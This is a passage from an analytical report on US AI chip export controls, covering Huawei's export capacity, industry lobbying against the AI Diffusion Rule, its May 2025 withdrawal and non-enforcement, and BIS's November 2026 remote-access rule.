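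To fill a gap left by the caps, however, Huawei would only have had to supply the chips that BIS refused, not match Nvidia's output. Its 2026 output exceeds the combined caps of 17 countries for 2025 to 2027. Exporting even a tenth of that could have made a real difference to one or two countries.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but probably more than a Tier 2 country's basic cap.

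China also badly needed Huawei's chips at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US controls, predicts that China's shortage will worsen as its demand for computing grows. That seems likely, but the article's claim that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. By those figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's.

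Quality matters less to some buyers than Anthropic's comparison implies. How fast a chip runs a finished model often depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's Ascend 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for the Nvidia chip. The B300 was about 3.4 times better on calculations per dollar. Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI concluded in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers would still prefer Western chips for training, but might train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they could not get Western ones. This somewhat supports the second link in the SIA's argument, since the caps would have made Western chips harder to get.

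By late 2026, Huawei was trying to sell AI computing abroad but had achieved little. In June it was still considering whether to deploy Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). In September it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November. A cloud service lets foreign customers use Chinese chips without importing them, so counts of exported chips could understate Huawei's reach.

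Malaysia's government was seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a $494 million state AI project, according to a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* overstated this by calling it the first known case of a foreign government "opting for" Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia had announced no decision on a supplier, as Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. The government's stated aim was control over national data. The caps cannot have caused its interest in Huawei, because BIS never enforced them.

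China is the closest example of a rival growing under American export controls. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian trade report. Xu has an interest in saying so, but several years of restrictions could plausibly have had that result. Tier 2 countries differed from China in that they would still have had access to large numbers of American chips and had no equivalent of Huawei to promote.

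These sales figures cannot settle whether the SIA was right, because buyers in 2025 and 2026 were never subject to the caps. Huawei's weak exports might mean that it had few chips to spare, which would support Anthropic's position. They might equally mean that foreign buyers did not need Huawei while they could buy from Nvidia, as the SIA would predict. The production estimates are more informative, since a memory shortage would have limited Huawei with or without the caps. They suggest that Huawei could have won some individual customers by 2027 but could not have replaced American suppliers across Tier 2. They do not show whether those first customers would have led to many more in the 2030s.

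## Company lobbying, the May 2025 withdrawal and the 2026 repeal

The SIA's members make and design chips, while many of the companies that lobbied alongside them buy chips and rent out the computing power. By the spring of 2025 both groups opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, though for partly different reasons.

### Chip sellers and cloud companies

The trade group ITI, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed joint letters with the SIA and also lobbied separately. In early January 2025 its chief executive, Jason Oxman, wrote to Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary. According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, Oxman criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing the rule in its final days, and ITI said the rule would cede the global market to competitors. About a week later, Neuffer made the same two complaints.

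Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that month, the trade news site MeriTalk later reported. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud and database company Oracle, wrote in a blog post that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company was confident it could comply fully with the rule. But in late February he urged the Trump administration to drop the limits on chip numbers in Tier 2 countries while keeping the security standards for data centres.

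Any limit on what customers can buy hurts a chip maker. Large American cloud companies were in a better position because, as universal validated end users, they would have been exempt from the country caps restricting their local competitors.

Smaller cloud companies would have gained less, because each approved operator's limits were proportional to its size. A company with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s could have put only 14,000 of them in any one Tier 2 country. This limit was awkward for operators with big plans in a single country, such as Oracle in Malaysia.

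Microsoft's change of tone suggests that even the best-placed companies saw drawbacks in the rule. One likely reason is that customers choosing a long-term supplier would worry about what Washington might restrict next. A witness made this argument to the Senate in May 2025, asking how a country could bet on suppliers that might be unable to meet its needs.

TechNet, another technology trade group, told the Trump administration that countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia had the means and motive to invest in computing outside American influence. It proposed security agreements between governments that would let partner countries get more chips. The administration later negotiated chip sales with individual governments, but TechNet had also wanted a strategy coordinated with a broad group of allies.

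### Foreign governments and Congress

The European Union objected that the rule divided its single market, with ten members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. A German company could have ordered chips for a large data centre in Munich without an individual licence, but not for one in Warsaw. On the day of the rule's release, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission said they were concerned about it and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

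Members of Congress disagreed about the rule, but not along party lines. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) supported the framework before its release but wanted it to be stricter about companies tied to the party, according to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025). In April, seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, to withdraw the rule, warning that buyers in Tier 2 countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes.

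### The announcement of 13 May 2025

Nvidia welcomed the rule's end on 7 May, six days before the official announcement. BIS announced the decision on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. BIS said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave the order not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to repeal and replace it but set no date for doing so.

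BIS's criticism of the rule's regulatory burden matches the SIA's complaint about onerous licensing, and its diplomatic reason resembles the SIA's objection to putting most NATO allies in Tier 2. But BIS did not repeat the SIA's main prediction, that foreign competitors would take the lost markets. It also did not mention the lack of consultation, which would have been hard to criticize while BIS was setting aside a published regulation by press release.

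BIS also issued three guidance documents that day. One warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risked violating US export controls. Penalties could include imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS had initially said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but soon softened this to a warning about risk. The other two documents covered the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models and signs that a customer might be diverting chips.

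BIS had thus made American chips easier to buy and chips from Huawei, their main Chinese rival, legally riskier to use. SIA members found the Huawei guidance hard to follow, although the changes should have suited the association. Aaron Woolf, an SIA policy director, told a BIS advisory committee in June 2025 that companies did not know what it meant to take any action "with respect to" a Chinese chip. A company selling ordinary, uncontrolled goods often cannot tell which chips its customers use. Woolf's remarks appear in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025).

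### What caused the withdrawal

The evidence that lobbying caused the withdrawal is circumstantial. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the decision "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". That is accurate about the timing but does not show what persuaded officials. The industry had made the same arguments to the Biden administration for weeks without success, so the change of president mattered a great deal. Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of Biden's AI policies.

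Trump also had a diplomatic reason to drop the caps. On the day of the announcement he was in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a state-owned AI company. Each chip had roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the order would have used about 90% of Saudi Arabia's basic cap unless Humain had won special approval. Chips for Saudi Arabia still needed a licence under the 2023 controls, so the US government could negotiate over each large sale.

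Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) later reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official who served under both Trump and Biden said the administration would do little on export controls until it had settled most of its trade agenda.

Lobbying probably helped by giving a new administration, already inclined to discard Biden's policies, ready-made arguments against the AI Diffusion Rule. The SIA's influence is impossible to separate from that of Nvidia, Microsoft or the European Commission.

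### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and at the June 2025 meeting Woolf said the lack of a formal repeal was creating "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty". BIS had told some companies that they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, even though it planned to rescind the rule. Felice Laird, a former Commerce Department official who advises mostly smaller companies, said she would still tell clients to comply with the published text. She pointed out that BIS had talked about heavier penalties and a longer period in which it could prosecute violations.

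By July 2025 officials were reconsidering whether to issue the promised replacement at all, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. Between those dates, Axios described draft regulations that one industry source called "diffusion 2.0". If this draft was the withdrawn rule, the timing suggests that industry pressure had some effect, but Axios also reported that the draft conflicted with what the White House wanted.

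In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, an expert named Wolf blamed the lack of coherent policy partly on departures from the White House. He said its specialists in AI, chips and chipmaking tools had all quit or lost their jobs early in 2025.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. In its May 2026 decision, GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished. But it found that a blanket policy of not enforcing the rule changed companies' rights and obligations, so Commerce should have submitted that policy to Congress. Commerce weakened its own case by telling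 GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The most serious doubt was about sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which had needed a licence since November 2023. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but did not say whether the older requirement still applied.

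It finally did so on 31 May 2026, in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said the requirement had applied throughout because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

Two days earlier, people outside the government had written an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", which soon circulated among officials. They argued that Chinese companies could now legally buy the best American chips in most countries outside China, and claimed that BIS had confirmed this to one company in a written advisory opinion. A BIS official told Hawkins that this was false and that no loophole had ever existed (*Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*). Asked about other written communications,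 the official said the agency was reviewing its records. Some Trump officials privately believed that such sales had been legal until the Sunday notice.

BIS has the better argument about the text of the regulations, since nobody had removed the requirement, but the companies have the stronger case on enforcement. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule that now contained the requirement, and it made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. It had also been warned almost a year earlier, in June 2025, when Woolf told its advisory committee that some SIA members did not know whether the 2022 and 2023 chip rules were "still applicable".

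It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought this way, and Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether they had bought any. Separate restrictions covered Nvidia's and AMD's own sales, so the question mainly concerned companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers. Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though no loophole existed, and some sellers did keep applying for licences, for example to supply Alibaba in Malaysia. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). An unnamed industry source quoted in The Standard's article of the same title put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Even 200,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100s each, would equal more than half of Epoch AI's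 estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

In 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tighter controls, published *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, which went further than the evidence. BIS had not admitted any such failure. The think tank also cited a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, but the region's data centre boom could explain the surge without illicit sales.

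Hawkins also described a possible second gap, involving chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Even when the Foundry Due Diligence Rule treats a chip as controlled, a foundry needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that sale. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said the AI Diffusion Rule contained that requirement. If BIS was not enforcing it, a Taiwanese or South Korean foundry could arguably make advanced chips for a Chinese company without a licence, though BIS denied this too.

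### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register. The repeal removed the tiers, the country caps and the control on model weights. BIS kept the licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule, so US controls still cover AI chips made in Taiwan.

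The new rule also adds a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Including the 45 countries under the 2023 controls, there are now about 50 where the destination alone can trigger a licence requirement.

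A Brazilian cloud company could have ordered 1,500 H100s without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. It now apparently needs a licence for any order, because the small-order exception is gone, although BIS can approve any number of chips. A Polish company can order 100,000 without a licence if it has no Chinese parent and will not rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

That last condition comes from the new control on remote access. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still use them in a Malaysian data centre. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, providing more than 12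 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, less than half the old annual limit for small orders. The control covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the targets as data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

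The SIA got much of what it wanted on caps and country tiers, but little on procedure or foundries.

| SIA complaint about the earlier rules | BIS's action in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip caps for most countries | Removed |
| A new list of trusted countries instead of existing groups | Removed; existing groups restored, with five countries added |
| No chance to comment before publication | Another interim final rule, with comments afterwards |
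| A foundry presumption that covers too many chips | Kept, with fewer ways to overcome it |
| Special treatment for the largest cloud companies | Validated end user limits removed, but American companies exempt in the five added countries |

The foundry changes worsen the problem the SIA raised about chips from designers that BIS has not approved. BIS has now closed some of the routes for such chips, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. This gives the government more control over Chinese companies that design chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it leaves foundries with fewer ways to show that an ordinary chip is harmless.

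The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) observed in April 2025 that a customer can use computing power without possessing the chips, and BIS later acted on this point about remote access. It is a good argument against judging risk only by where chips are located, but an equally good one for regulating cloud services, which creates new checks for the SIA's members and their customers.

John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who had backed the Biden framework, supported the new rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

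The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned at the time of the withdrawal that controlling countries one at a time would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America. It thought officials might eventually tire of this approach and return to something like the tiers. BIS has partly done so by again treating embargoed countries, risky countries and the rest differently, but the middle group is far smaller than Tier 2 and has no caps.

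The procedure was in some ways more abrupt than the one the SIA had attacked. The new rule took effect three days after BIS put the text on public display, whereas the Biden administration had given companies four months before most of its rule's requirements applied. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.
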